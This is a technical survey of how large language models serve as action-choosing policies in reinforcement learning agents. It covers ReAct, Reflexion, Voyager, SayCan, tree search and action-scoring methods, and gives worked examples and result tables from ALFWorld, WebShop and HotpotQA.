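# Large language models as policies in reinforcement learning agents: ReAct, Reflexion, Voyager and the alternatives

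## What it means for a language model to be the policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, the agent, acts in an environment, observes the result, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Traditionally that rule is a lookup table or a neural network that starts from random weights and learns one task. A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Researchers use such models in reinforcement learning agents because a model trained on a lot of writing about kitchens, shops and computer games starts with some information about what to do in them.

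In the best-known designs, the language model chooses the actions itself. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) prompts a model to write out its reasoning between actions. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that writes notes on its failures and tries again. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes one that plays Minecraft and keeps the programs that worked. A language model can also help to make a separate policy that takes less compute to run, and then that policy chooses the actions without it.

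### The vocabulary, on a household task

One task in ALFWorld, a text game set in simulated homes, is to heat a mug and put it on the coffee table. The agent is standing in front of a closed microwave with the mug inside.

The *state* is the complete condition of the world at one moment. ALFWorld's engine stores it as a list of facts. In an example nearly identical to one in *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), the player is at the microwave, the mug is in the microwave, the microwave is closed, and the microwave can be opened. An *action* changes the state. The command "open microwave 1" replaces the fact "closed" with the fact "open". The *observation* is the part of the state that the agent receives, here a line of text saying that the microwave is closed. The state includes the mug's location but the observation does not, so the agent has to search for the mug.

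The *reward* is a number that the environment returns after an action. In ALFWorld, it usually comes late. *SAPO* (2026), a paper on training such agents, describes a single outcome reward at the end of the attempt. For example, the agent might get 1 for the action that puts the hot mug on the coffee table and 0 for every action before it. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting state to success, failure or a step limit. A *trajectory* is the record of an episode's observations, actions and rewards, and a *rollout* is the process of producing one.

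The *return* adds up the rewards of an episode, and a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the ones that come later:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The agent needs five actions from the closed microwave (open it, take the mug, heat the mug, go to the coffee table, put the mug down). With γ = 0.99, the final reward of 1 is discounted to 0.99⁴, about 0.96. If the agent wanders and finishes on its thirtieth action, the reward is discounted to 0.99²⁹, about 0.75. With γ = 1, both returns would be the same.

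A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in a given state s. Reinforcement learning aims to find a policy with the highest expected return. When the agent is in front of the microwave, a good policy puts most of its probability on "open microwave 1". The agent rarely sees the whole state, so the policy usually has to use the history of observations and actions instead. *EnvRL* (2026) defines the policy this way for text environments. For example, an agent that has opened six empty drawers cannot tell from the latest observation alone which six they were.

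### From next-token probabilities to actions

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. It becomes a policy once somebody writes the situation down as text and reads the output as an action. The model's *context* is the text it reads before it produces its next output. In the ALFWorld prompt of *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), the context begins with a statement that the model is a home robot. It then lists ten skills, such as "go to [object]" and "heat [object] with [object]", with an instruction to give one of them after the word "Action:". Whatever the model writes there becomes the command. Other formats also include reasoning, as in *SAPO*, where each response has a reasoning segment and a command between tags, and only the command goes to the environment.

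The probability of an action follows from the probabilities of its tokens. If the action consists of the tokens y₁ to y_L and h is the history in the context, then

π(a | h) = p(y₁ | h) × p(y₂ | h, y₁) × … × p(y_L | h, y₁, …, y_L₋₁)

Suppose the model gives "open" a probability of 0.8, then "microwave" 0.9, and then "1" and the end of the command close to 1 each. The policy's probability for the whole action is the product of these, about 0.72. *AgentRL* (2025) sets out this factorisation because training depends on it. An algorithm can make a good action more likely by raising the probabilities of the action's tokens. The environment reacts only to finished commands, so *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) attaches each turn's reward to the token that ends the command and gives every other token zero.

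Pretraining can give a policy enough initial success to have rewards to learn from. Shridhar and colleagues' 2020 ALFWorld agent had practically none. They first tried to train it by reinforcement learning, with a network that had to learn to compose commands token by token. They estimated the chance of producing a valid ten-token command at random to be about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The agent made no progress, and they switched to imitating a rule-based expert. Wang and Ammanabrolu also withheld any list of valid commands, but they started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a pretrained model with seven billion parameters. Before any training on the task, it completed 65% of the quests in a simple text game. The comparison is loose, since a four-step quest in two rooms is much easier than most of ALFWorld, and a smaller model of the same family completed only 15%.

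### Four places for the model

*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) mainly distinguishes between direct and indirect uses of the model. In a *direct policy*, the model's output is the agent's next action. In a household task, for example, the agent program calls the model when the agent is in front of the microwave, again once the door is open, and so on until the mug is on the table.

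A language model can also contribute indirectly, by scoring behaviour. The simplest method is to show it an observation and ask for a number. Klissarov and colleagues get better results from *AI feedback*, in which the model compares two observations, such as a mug in the hand and a closed microwave, and picks the one that shows more progress towards the goal. They use many such preferences to train a *reward model*, which gives any new observation a numerical score. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a separate neural network, the *policy network*, to choose actions that earn high scores.

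The model can also write the reward function as an ordinary program, or *reward code*, while a policy network again chooses the actions. In the mug example, the program might return 0.2 once the agent holds the mug, 0.5 once the mug is hot and 1 when it reaches the table. *Eureka* (2023) uses a model to write a batch of reward functions, measures how well each one serves the task, and adds the best one, with comments on its results, to the prompt for the next batch.

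Finally, the model can write the policy as a program, called *policy code*. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) give a model Python descriptions of the states, actions and reward function. The model returns candidate programs, ten per round in the main experiments. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill run each program in the environment and show the model how the best one did before asking for the next round. They chose this over asking for an action at every step because they think step-by-step prompting does not scale naturally to long tasks.

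| Place of the model | What it produces | When it runs | What picks the actions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It acts | The next action | At every decision, in training and in use | The language model |
| It scores behaviour | Scores, or preferences between observations | Before or during the training of a policy network | The policy network |
| It writes the reward | Reward code | A limited number of times, between training runs | The policy network |
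| It writes the policy | Policy code | In each round of revision | The program |

The last column largely determines the running cost. A thousand episodes of thirty actions each require thirty thousand model calls if the agent asks for one action per call, and none in the other three arrangements.

Language models can also fill other roles in an agent. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, has separate headings for language models that preprocess the agent's input and for language models that predict how the environment will change. The boundaries between roles are not always clear. Voyager's model writes programs, which look like policy code, but it writes a new one for each new task and revises it as the game goes on. It fits best as a direct policy whose actions are programs. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill distinguish Voyager from their own method because Voyager's programs have to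 satisfy a task described in words, while theirs have to maximise a specified reward function.

### Where the model sits, and whether its weights change

A *frozen model* is a language model whose weights stay the same while the agent learns. The model's place in the agent doesn't determine whether it is frozen, though common labels can suggest that it does. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024) sorts 24 studies by which of the two techniques, reinforcement learning or language models, helps the other. Its "policy" branch includes both studies where the language model is the policy being trained and studies where it only assists that training. A builder who reads that a language model "is used for the policy" therefore can't tell from that description whether the model is frozen.

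The experiments show that a language model's role in an agent is independent of whether its weights are trained. Yao and colleagues ran most of their ReAct tests on a frozen model, Google's PaLM-540B, but they also fine-tuned two smaller PaLM models on 3,000 successful trajectories. The model chose the actions in both cases. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained their seven-billion-parameter model on the game's reward while it still chose the actions, and its success rate on those four-step quests rose from 65% to 98%. Klissarov and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model that served as a scorer and did poorly on a robot task. When a language model writes reward code, it normally stays frozen even through a long training run, because the weights that change belong to the policy network.

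A language model's output depends on its weights and its context. Reflexion, Voyager and the main form of ReAct all keep the weights frozen, so "learning" here can only mean improving the context or the store from which the agent program fills it.

- In ReAct the model adds thoughts to its own context, meaning text that changes nothing in the environment. They last for one episode, and the next begins with the original prompt.
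- Reflexion carries text from one attempt to the next. Shinn and colleagues accordingly define the policy as the agent's memory together with the model's parameters. They usually cap the memory at one to three notes, because the context has a maximum length.
- Voyager keeps a *skill library*, a store of working programs that it can retrieve for new tasks, even in a new game world. Its model, GPT-4, sits behind an interface that gives no access to the weights.

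Anyone who can send a prompt can use this kind of learning, and a person can read and correct what the agent has learned. But the learning lasts only as long as the notes that store it. If Reflexion's notes are deleted, the agent is only as good as it was on its first attempt.

### The test environments

**ALFWorld** turns household tasks from a visual robot simulator into text games. There are six types: put an object somewhere, examine one under a lamp, clean, heat or cool one and put it away, or place two of a kind. Shridhar and colleagues supply 3,553 training games and 134 test games set in rooms that don't appear in training, and both ReAct and Reflexion report results on those 134. When a command fails, the game returns only "Nothing happens". Success rates from different papers may not be comparable, because step limits and the help given to the agent vary. Shridhar and colleagues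 stop training episodes at 50 steps, Yao and colleagues note that some games take an expert more than 50, and one of Reflexion's stopping rules ends an attempt after 30 actions. Some experimenters also give the agent a list of valid commands at each step, which makes the game much easier.

**WebShop** is a simulated online shop. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, filled it with 1.18 million products from Amazon and collected 12,087 written instructions. The agent can search or click a button, and the episode ends when it buys. The reward is a fraction:

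reward = type match × (attributes met + options met + price met) ÷ (attributes asked + options asked + 1)

One instruction is to buy black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have soft soles and cost under 90 dollars. It specifies two attributes, one option and a price, so an agent that buys a pair matching everything except the colour gets a reward of ¾. Success requires a reward of exactly 1, so the average score (the mean reward times 100) is well above the success rate. The best agent in the original paper scored 62.4 and succeeded 28.7% of the time. The human experts, the seven best of thirteen recruited workers, scored 82.1 and succeeded 59.6% of the time. Higher scores are possible, since the task takes patience and some of the workers ran out of it.

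**HotpotQA** (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) began as a dataset of about 113,000 questions written by crowd workers, most of which need facts from two Wikipedia articles. One asks for the former band of the member of Mother Love Bone who died shortly before the release of the group's album "Apple". The reader has to identify Andrew Wood in one article and find his earlier band, Malfunkshun, in another. For ReAct, Yao and colleagues turned the dataset into an environment by withholding the articles and giving the model three actions: *search* returns the first five sentences of a page or suggests similar titles, *lookup* finds the next sentence containing a given string, and *finish* submits an answer. The usual evaluator, which decides whether an attempt succeeded, requires an exact match with the stored answer, so it rejects correct answers that are worded differently. These made up 29%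 of the ReAct failures that Yao and colleagues sampled.

Unlike the other environments, Minecraft, a three-dimensional building game, has no score to maximise and no storyline. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) made it usable for research by providing a simulator and 1,581 tasks that a program can check, such as crafting a gold pickaxe. It also includes 1,560 creative tasks, such as building a haunted house, that have no simple test of success. Wang and colleagues built Voyager on top of MineDojo and used Mineflayer, a JavaScript interface, for motor control. GPT-4 therefore receives the agent's inventory, health and surroundings as text, without the screen image. Because there was no reward to report, Wang and colleagues measured how many different items the agent obtained, how far it travelled and how soon it made better tools.

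## Connecting the model to an environment

The program that connects a language model to its environment writes the context before each call to the model and turns the output into an action. Its design can greatly affect how often the agent succeeds. In one robot experiment from 2022, two kinds of written feedback raised the success rate from 20% to 90% with the same frozen model.

### What goes into the context

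The simplest choice is to keep the task and every observation and action so far in the context. The agent loses no information, but the context grows at every step. If each step adds 300 tokens, the fiftieth call processes about 15,000 tokens, and all fifty calls together process about 380,000 unless the software reuses earlier computation. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes this growth as a major limitation of training on full histories.

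Many agents therefore keep only the last K steps. The context stays about the same length, but with K = 3, an agent that has opened six empty drawers may open the first three again. He and colleagues also point out a problem for training algorithms that compare actions taken in the same state. Two attempts can reach that state by different routes, so the model chooses from different contexts, which biases the comparison. Using only steps with identical histories would avoid the bias, but such steps were scarce.

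An agent doesn't need history when each observation contains the whole state. In *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025) give their model only the current state in two grid games, Snake and Frozen Lake. Each prompt lists the coordinates of everything on the board and draws the board in text characters. Leaving out history wouldn't work in ALFWorld, where the mug an agent is looking for may be inside a closed microwave.

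A summary shortens the context, but it can omit something the agent needs later, and then no later context contains it either. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) tested a summary on a simulated robot arm that had to stack blocks. When the context listed only the objects on the table, the arm finished the stack in 4% of episodes. A report on whether the last action had succeeded raised this to 10%, and a list of the subgoals reached so far raised it to 26%. A half-built tower can fall over, which a report on the last action doesn't cover. In the version with subgoals, the model also wrote out some reasoning, which may account for part of the gain.

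### How much each decision covers

Language models have done poorly when each decision is as small as a motor command. Klissarov and colleagues used GPT-4o as a direct policy in four environments. On web tasks, where the actions are coarse, it matched a policy network trained on AI feedback, but it didn't in the other environments, and it did badly at controlling a robot arm through small continuous movements. To find out why, they gave a model an observation and an action, and asked which of two observations came next. The model did relatively poorly even though the wrong option was random. Poor predictions of what actions do can't be the whole explanation, since the model also failed as a policy for the word game Wordle, and its prediction results there didn't explain the failure.

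Named actions are larger than basic moves, and their names resemble text the model has read. In the cooking game Overcooked, the basic moves are up, down, left, right and stay. *True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with actions such as "Get-Tomato" and "Chop", each of which may take several moves. Text about salads often mentions getting a tomato but rarely mentions moving left. Voyager's actions are larger still, since each one is a program.

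On a robot, the language model can choose among skills while a separate controller works the motors. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built an early example called SayCan for a mobile robot in an office kitchen. Each skill has a short description, a controller and a value function, which estimates the controller's chance of success from the current state. SayCan works in a loop:

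1. The language model gives the probability of each skill's description as the next step of the instruction.
2. The value function gives the probability that the skill would succeed now.
3. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and runs the skill with the highest product.
4. It adds that skill's description to the context and starts again, until "done" has the highest score.

Suppose, for example, that somebody has spilled a drink and there is no sponge in view. The language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3, and the value functions give them 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge.

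Ahn and colleagues tried 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Human raters judged 84% of the plans correct, and the robot completed 74% of the instructions. Without the value functions, only 67% of the plans were correct. The drop was largest, from 64% to 18%, for eleven instructions that depended on the current situation, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. The controllers limit what the robot can do, however good the plans are. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot carried out only a third of them.

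SayCan adds a skill to the context whether or not it worked, so the text doesn't show that the robot dropped the can. *Inner Monologue* fixes this by adding feedback to the prompt after each skill. Huang, Xia and colleagues compared the two in a kitchen over 120 trials, in some of which people deliberately disrupted the robot. SayCan succeeded in 30.8% of trials, a version with success reports in 48.7%, and one that also listed the objects present in 60.4%. People supplied the object descriptions, which may have been more accurate than an automatic system's. On a second robot, which moved objects on a table, success rose from 20% to 90%. The weaker version received one list of objects at the start, while the stronger one received a new list and a success report after every step. Each of the two tasks had only ten runs. Feedback can also be wrong, and a false report of failure makes the robot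 retry needlessly, while a false report of success hides the failure.

### From text to a legal action

One way to get actions from the model is to let it write freely and have a parser look for a command in the output. In Dilkes and colleagues' agent, the parser returns either a legal action or an "invalid" marker, in which case the agent does nothing that turn. During training, they also subtract 0.5 from the reward for each invalid action and each missing or misplaced tag. This method needs only one model call per action, regardless of how many actions exist, but every rejected output wastes a step.

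**Mapping to the nearest legal action.** Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, asked models for plans in VirtualHome, a household simulator that accepts 47,522 steps. Many of the steps the models proposed were sensible but illegal. "I first walk to the bedroom" has the wrong form, "microwave the chocolate milk" uses words the simulator lacks, and "open TV" should be "switch on TV". Their program uses a second, smaller model to turn each phrase into a vector, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar vectors. It then picks the legal step whose vector is closest, giving some weight to how probable the original phrase was, and adds that step to the context before asking for the next one.

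Mapping each step of a plan to the nearest legal action makes more plans executable, but it can also make them less accurate. With the 12-billion-parameter Codex model, the full method, which also puts a similar solved task in the prompt as an example, raised the share of plans that the simulator could run from 18% to 79%. The rest of the method without the mapping reached 31%. However, the share of plans that human judges rated correct fell from 65% to 55%. Some steps, such as "Brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", have no single legal equivalent, so the nearest action leaves something out. Mapping can also turn an obvious error into a legal but wrong action, which is harder to notice.

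**Scoring every legal action.** The program can instead take a list of the legal actions and compute the probability of each from its tokens, so the agent never produces an illegal action. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) uses this method for an agent called GLAM, although the method requires a separate pass through the model for each action.

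Multiplying token probabilities favours short actions. Take one action of two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and another of four tokens with 0.7 each:

- two tokens: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- four tokens: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

The shorter action wins, although the model gave every token of the longer one a higher probability. The usual correction divides the logarithm of the action's probability by its number of tokens:

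score(a) = log π(a | h) ÷ number of tokens in a

The scores are now log 0.5 ≈ −0.69 and log 0.7 ≈ −0.36, so the longer action scores higher. To get a policy, the program exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. If these are the only two actions, the longer one's probability rises from 49% to 58%.

Tan and colleagues found that this corrects too much, and their method, TWOSOME, divides by the number of words instead. The two methods give different scores when the tokenizer splits a word, as it splits "chop" into "ch" and "op". Their model usually gave "ch" a probability between 0 and 20%, but it gave "op" 90 to 99% after "ch", because no other word in the prompt began with "ch". The second token adds almost no information, yet it raises the average. If "ch" has a probability of 0.1 and "op" has 0.95, the whole word has a probability of 0.095. Dividing by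 two tokens gives it the same score as a single token with a probability of 0.31, so "chop" would beat a one-token action with a probability of 0.2. Dividing by one word leaves it at 0.095.

Tan and colleagues then trained the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model with reinforcement learning on two cooking and two household tasks, with three runs of each. With either correction, the model reached 100% success on all four tasks. Without any correction, success averaged 67% on two of them, with a spread consistent with two perfect runs and one complete failure. On the cooking tasks, the model learned more slowly when dividing by tokens than when dividing by words.

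Wording affects the scores too. "Pick up the tomato" works better than "pick up tomato", because the model gives "tomato" a very low probability after a verb without an article. Repeating a noun in the observation raises the score of actions that contain it. Tan and colleagues recommend this to encourage preferred actions, but a designer can also put part of the solution into the prompt this way by accident.

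Scoring suits short lists of actions, such as the ten in TWOSOME's pancake-heating task. Scoring all of VirtualHome's steps would take 47,522 evaluations per decision. The method also needs token probabilities. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025), a paper on search with language models, had to replace a score of this kind with a separate evaluator because the commercial interface it used didn't supply those probabilities.

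### How far ahead to plan

An agent can request a whole plan at the start and then carry it out. This can take a single model call, but it works only if the first observation contains everything relevant and every step succeeds. The VirtualHome plans had no observations to draw on, so they could not handle a task such as stacking two plates to the right of a cup. The table robot that received one list of objects at the start had the same weakness, because some objects were hidden behind others and never entered its plan.

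An agent that chooses one step at a time can use each result to decide what to do next. This requires at least one model call per step, and the environment only has to return the next observation. However, the agent commits to each action without comparing the outcomes of the alternatives.

Tree search makes that comparison. The usual algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree in which each node is a state and each branch an action. It repeatedly walks down the tree to a promising node, adds some possible next actions, follows one line to an end, and uses the result to update the value of every node on the path. To choose a branch on the way down, it computes

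UCT(s) = V(s) + w √(ln N(p) ÷ N(s))

V(s) is the average result of the attempts through node s, N(s) is the number of visits to it, N(p) is the number of visits to its parent, and w sets the weight on exploration. Say the parent has 20 visits. One child has a value of 0.6 after 15 visits and the other 0.4 after 5. With w = 1, their scores are about 1.05 and 1.17, so the search tries the second child, which it has explored less.

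A search needs a way to determine what each action would lead to. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, use the language model itself as a simulator. Their method, RAP, uses one prompt to generate actions and another to predict the state that would follow. They tested it on Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle. A program listed the legal moves, and the reward combined the model's probability for a move with the number of goal conditions it would meet. RAP solved 64% of problems that took two, four or six moves, while prompting for step-by-step reasoning without search failed almost completely. RAP needs no real environment during the search, but a wrong prediction of the next state can invalidate everything below it in the search tree.

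*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) presents LATS, an agent that searches by acting in the environment itself. LATS samples five actions at a node, carries each one out, and scores the results after reading the new observations. The score combines the model's own rating with how often it proposed the same action. LATS also keeps notes on failed attempts, as Reflexion does. All the results below used GPT-3.5.

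| Method | HotpotQA, exact match | WebShop, average score | WebShop, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, one attempt | 32% | 53.8 | 28% |
| ReAct, best of several attempts | 38% | 59.1 | 32% |
| Reflexion | 51% | 64.2 | 35% |
| LATS | 63% | 75.9 | 38% |

LATS is most fairly compared with repeated ReAct attempts, which had the same limit of 50 on HotpotQA and 30 on WebShop. The WebShop test had only 50 instructions, so LATS's lead over the best of several ReAct attempts amounts to three purchases. On HotpotQA, the environment reported whether each submitted answer was correct, which wouldn't be possible with a real user's question. Without the model's rating, LATS scored 37% there, about the same as repeated ReAct.

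LATS also has to return to earlier states. This is easy with Wikipedia searches, because restoring the earlier text restores the state. Each WebShop attempt ends with a purchase, so the agent may buy up to 30 products before it settles on one. This works in a simulated shop, but a real shop would ship every order. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some environments can't return to an earlier state. LATS also uses many tokens, averaging about 173,000 per successful search on HotpotQA.

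Later work keeps the basic algorithm and mostly changes how it scores nodes and uses model calls. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, compares the scoring rules. RAP scores the current action and state, ReST-MCTS* uses a model to estimate the value of the reasoning so far, and Retro-Search continues each step to a final answer and checks the answer. *Chain-in-Tree* tries to return to sequential reasoning within the search. It tested RAP with Claude models on ten Blocksworld problems and found that exploration was limited in one of its variants, even after changes meant to encourage it.

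*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 50 to 200 iterations as an example setting for LATS. The agent then takes the first action that the search visited most often. With 100 iterations, five candidates per iteration and ten further steps per candidate, a single decision would take about 5,000 model calls. Such a search makes sense when a mistake would be serious and the agent has a resettable copy of the environment that takes little compute to run.

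### Signs of a bad interface

**Illegal actions.** Storing the raw output next to the parsed action and sorting the failures helps identify their causes. A badly formatted command or an unknown object name usually calls for a clearer prompt or a list of legal actions. A well-formed command at the wrong time, such as taking milk from a closed fridge, suggests that the context lacks part of the state. A low rate of illegal actions doesn't show that the interface works. In the VirtualHome tests, the simulator could run 39% of the plans from a small GPT-2 model but only 8% of those from the much larger GPT-3. Small models often produced legal plans by copying the example in the prompt, which was for a different task.

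An agent that reads only the current observation can get stuck in a loop if the program always takes the most probable output, because the same context normally produces the same action. When an action changes nothing, the context stays identical and the agent repeats the action until it reaches the step limit. Random sampling may not help much, since an action with a probability of 0.9 still has a 35% chance of being chosen ten times in a row. Adding the last few actions and an explicit failure message changes the context. A list of legal actions doesn't prevent loops. Tan and colleagues describe a model that may keep trying to put lettuce on a chopping board that already holds a tomato, because it has no information that the board holds only one item.

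An agent that loses track of state may search the same drawer again or stop after bringing one of two objects. To find the cause, a builder can take the saved context from just before the mistake, add a correct summary by hand and call the model again. If the action improves, the interface had left something out or made it hard to find. If it doesn't, the fault probably lies with the model. SayCan's context listed every skill chosen so far, yet most of its failures on long tasks came from stopping too early, so more history would not have helped.

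## Running one episode with ReAct

ReAct prompts a language model to write notes to itself between its actions. If A is the set of actions that the environment accepts, Yao and colleagues enlarge it to

Â = A ∪ L

where L is the set of all possible texts. An output from L is a thought, which changes only the context. Writing cₜ for the context at step t:

- after an action, cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, action, observation)
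- after a thought, cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought)

Adding thoughts to the possible actions would make the problem much harder for an agent that learns from scratch, because there is no limit to the number of possible thoughts and almost all of them are useless. ReAct depends on a pretrained model that already gives sensible thoughts a high probability. A few example episodes in the prompt, with thoughts written by a person, show the model the format.

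A thought can only help by changing the probabilities of later actions. If the model writes a thought z before an action a, then

π(a | h) = Σ_z p(z | h) × p(a | h, z)

Suppose an agent holding a dirty knife goes to the sink with probability 0.95 if it first writes a thought naming the sink as the next stop, and with probability 0.3 if it doesn't. If it writes such a thought 80% of the time, its overall probability of going to the sink is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.82.

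### The loop and an episode

```
context = instruction + example episodes + task + first observation
repeat until the task ends or the step limit is reached:
    output = model(context)
    if output is a thought:
        context = context + output + "OK."
    else:
        observation = environment(output)
        context = context + output + observation
```

In ALFWorld, a thought is a line that begins with "think:", and the program returns "OK." Because the context grows with every step, the agent takes in far more tokens than it generates. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, report about 14 million input tokens and 150,000 output tokens for the 134 ALFWorld test games, or roughly 104,000 input and 1,100 output tokens per game.

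Yao and colleagues print a complete episode in which the agent has to put a clean knife on a countertop:

1. The agent writes a plan: find a knife, clean it in the sink, put it on a countertop. A second thought lists places where a knife is likely to be.
2. It goes to six cabinets, three drawers and a countertop. Six of the cabinets and drawers are closed, and it doesn't open any of them. Luckily, there is a knife on the second countertop.
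3. It notes that it has found a knife, and takes it.
4. It notes that the sink comes next, goes there and cleans the knife.
5. It notes that the knife now has to go on a countertop, walks to one and puts it down.

The episode takes sixteen actions and five thoughts. Without thoughts, the same model finds the knife sooner, at the second place it looks. It then tries to clean the knife at a countertop, and the game returns "Nothing happens". After that, it keeps moving among the three countertops, trying to pick up knives and clean the one it has, and never goes to the sink.

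The thoughts in this episode are *sparse*, meaning that the model decides when to write one, and most moves have none. Yao and colleagues use sparse thoughts for long action sequences and *dense* thoughts, one before every action, for question answering. One of their HotpotQA examples asks whom the Simpsons character Milhouse was named after. The first search returns an introduction that doesn't say. The model notes this in a thought, along with a plan to look up the words "named after". The lookup returns a sentence about Richard Nixon, and the model draws the answer from it in another thought. Every observation in this example is new text to interpret, whereas opening the fourth drawer after the third takes little reasoning.

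### The 2022 experiments

These tests used PaLM-540B, which newer models have long since overtaken. For each ALFWorld task type, Yao and colleagues annotated three training episodes and wrote six prompts, one for each ordered pair of episodes. For the comparison without thoughts, they deleted the thoughts from the same episodes. Each WebShop prompt contained one example.

| Method | ALFWorld success, best prompt | ALFWorld success, average | WebShop success | WebShop average score |
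|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 71% | 57% | 40.0% | 66.6 |
| Acting without thoughts | 45% | not given | 30.1% | 62.3 |
| Imitation learning | 37% (BUTLER) | not given | 29.1% | 59.9 |
| Human experts | not given | not given | 59.6% | 82.1 |

Even the worst of the six ReAct prompts, at 48%, beat the best prompt without thoughts. The gap is smaller if a builder can pick a prompt for each task type. The best scores on the six types average 75% with ReAct and 64% without thoughts, and both methods reach 41% on the task of placing two objects. Choosing the best prompt by its score on the test games inflates both methods' scores.

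BUTLER is Shridhar and colleagues' imitation learner, trained on 100,000 expert episodes for each task type. It is a far smaller network than PaLM-540B, so comparing ReAct with BUTLER's 37% can't separate the effect of prompting from that of model size. Yao and colleagues also mention a GPT-2 model, fine-tuned on 3,553 games, that did much better than BUTLER. They left it out of the comparison because it was trained on all the task types together.

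The content of the thoughts seems to have mattered too. In one ablation, modelled on Inner Monologue, the model could use thoughts only to break down the goal and restate the current subgoal. It couldn't use them to note that a subgoal was complete or suggest where an object might be. This version reached 53% at best, although it wrote thoughts more often than ReAct did. In the knife game, its first thought was to find "a clean knife". It then put the dirty knife on the countertop and kept repeating the same command.

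In one WebShop task, the agent had to buy a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under 50 dollars. Without thoughts, it opened the first result, bought a hundred-pack of strawberry banana crisps for 85 dollars, and earned a reward of 0.125. With thoughts, it compared three results, ruled out two, chose the right flavour and size, and earned the full reward.

The results on question answering were less clear. The main alternative was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing and answers from memory. A stronger variant, self-consistency, samples 21 such answers and takes the most common one. In the second dataset, FEVER, the model must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information to tell.

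| Method | HotpotQA, exact match | FEVER, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Chain of thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Self-consistency, 21 samples | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Acting without thoughts | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct, then self-consistency if it gives no answer | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Self-consistency, then ReAct if no answer gets half the votes | 34.2% | 64.6% |
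| Best trained systems at the time | 67.5% | 89.5% |

On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons from memory. To find out why, Yao and colleagues sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect trajectories from each method and labelled them by hand. Of the ReAct failures, 47% were reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspect that the loops came partly from always choosing the most probable output. Another 23% of the failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, and the rest were correct answers that exact match rejected. None of the ReAct failures came from invented facts, which caused 56% of the chain-of-thought failures.

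The agent sometimes reached a right answer through unsound reasoning. When asked which board game came out first, San Marco or About Time, it read about a district of Venice and a 2013 film instead of the games, and concluded that San Marco was older. The evaluator accepted the answer. Such cases made up 6% of ReAct's labeled successes and 14% of chain of thought's.

The smaller PaLM models, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, did worse with ReAct than with any of the other prompts, since they had to learn both reasoning and acting from a few examples. After fine-tuning on 3,000 successful trajectories, ReAct became the best of the four methods that Yao and colleagues compared. The fine-tuned 8-billion model beat the 62-billion model with any of the four prompts, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model beat PaLM-540B with any of them. Fine-tuning on answers alone, or on reasoning without searches,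 helped much less. Yao and colleagues think this is because it teaches the model to memorise facts, while ReAct trajectories teach it how to look them up.

### Do the examples do the work?

Verma and colleagues argue that ReAct works because the examples in the prompt resemble the task. They tested ReAct on ALFWorld with four newer models and changed only the example episodes. The two GPT-3.5 models played all 134 games, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played 60 each. The table gives some of the success rates, in percent.

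| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Thoughts replaced by a stock phrase | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Objects and places renamed with synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
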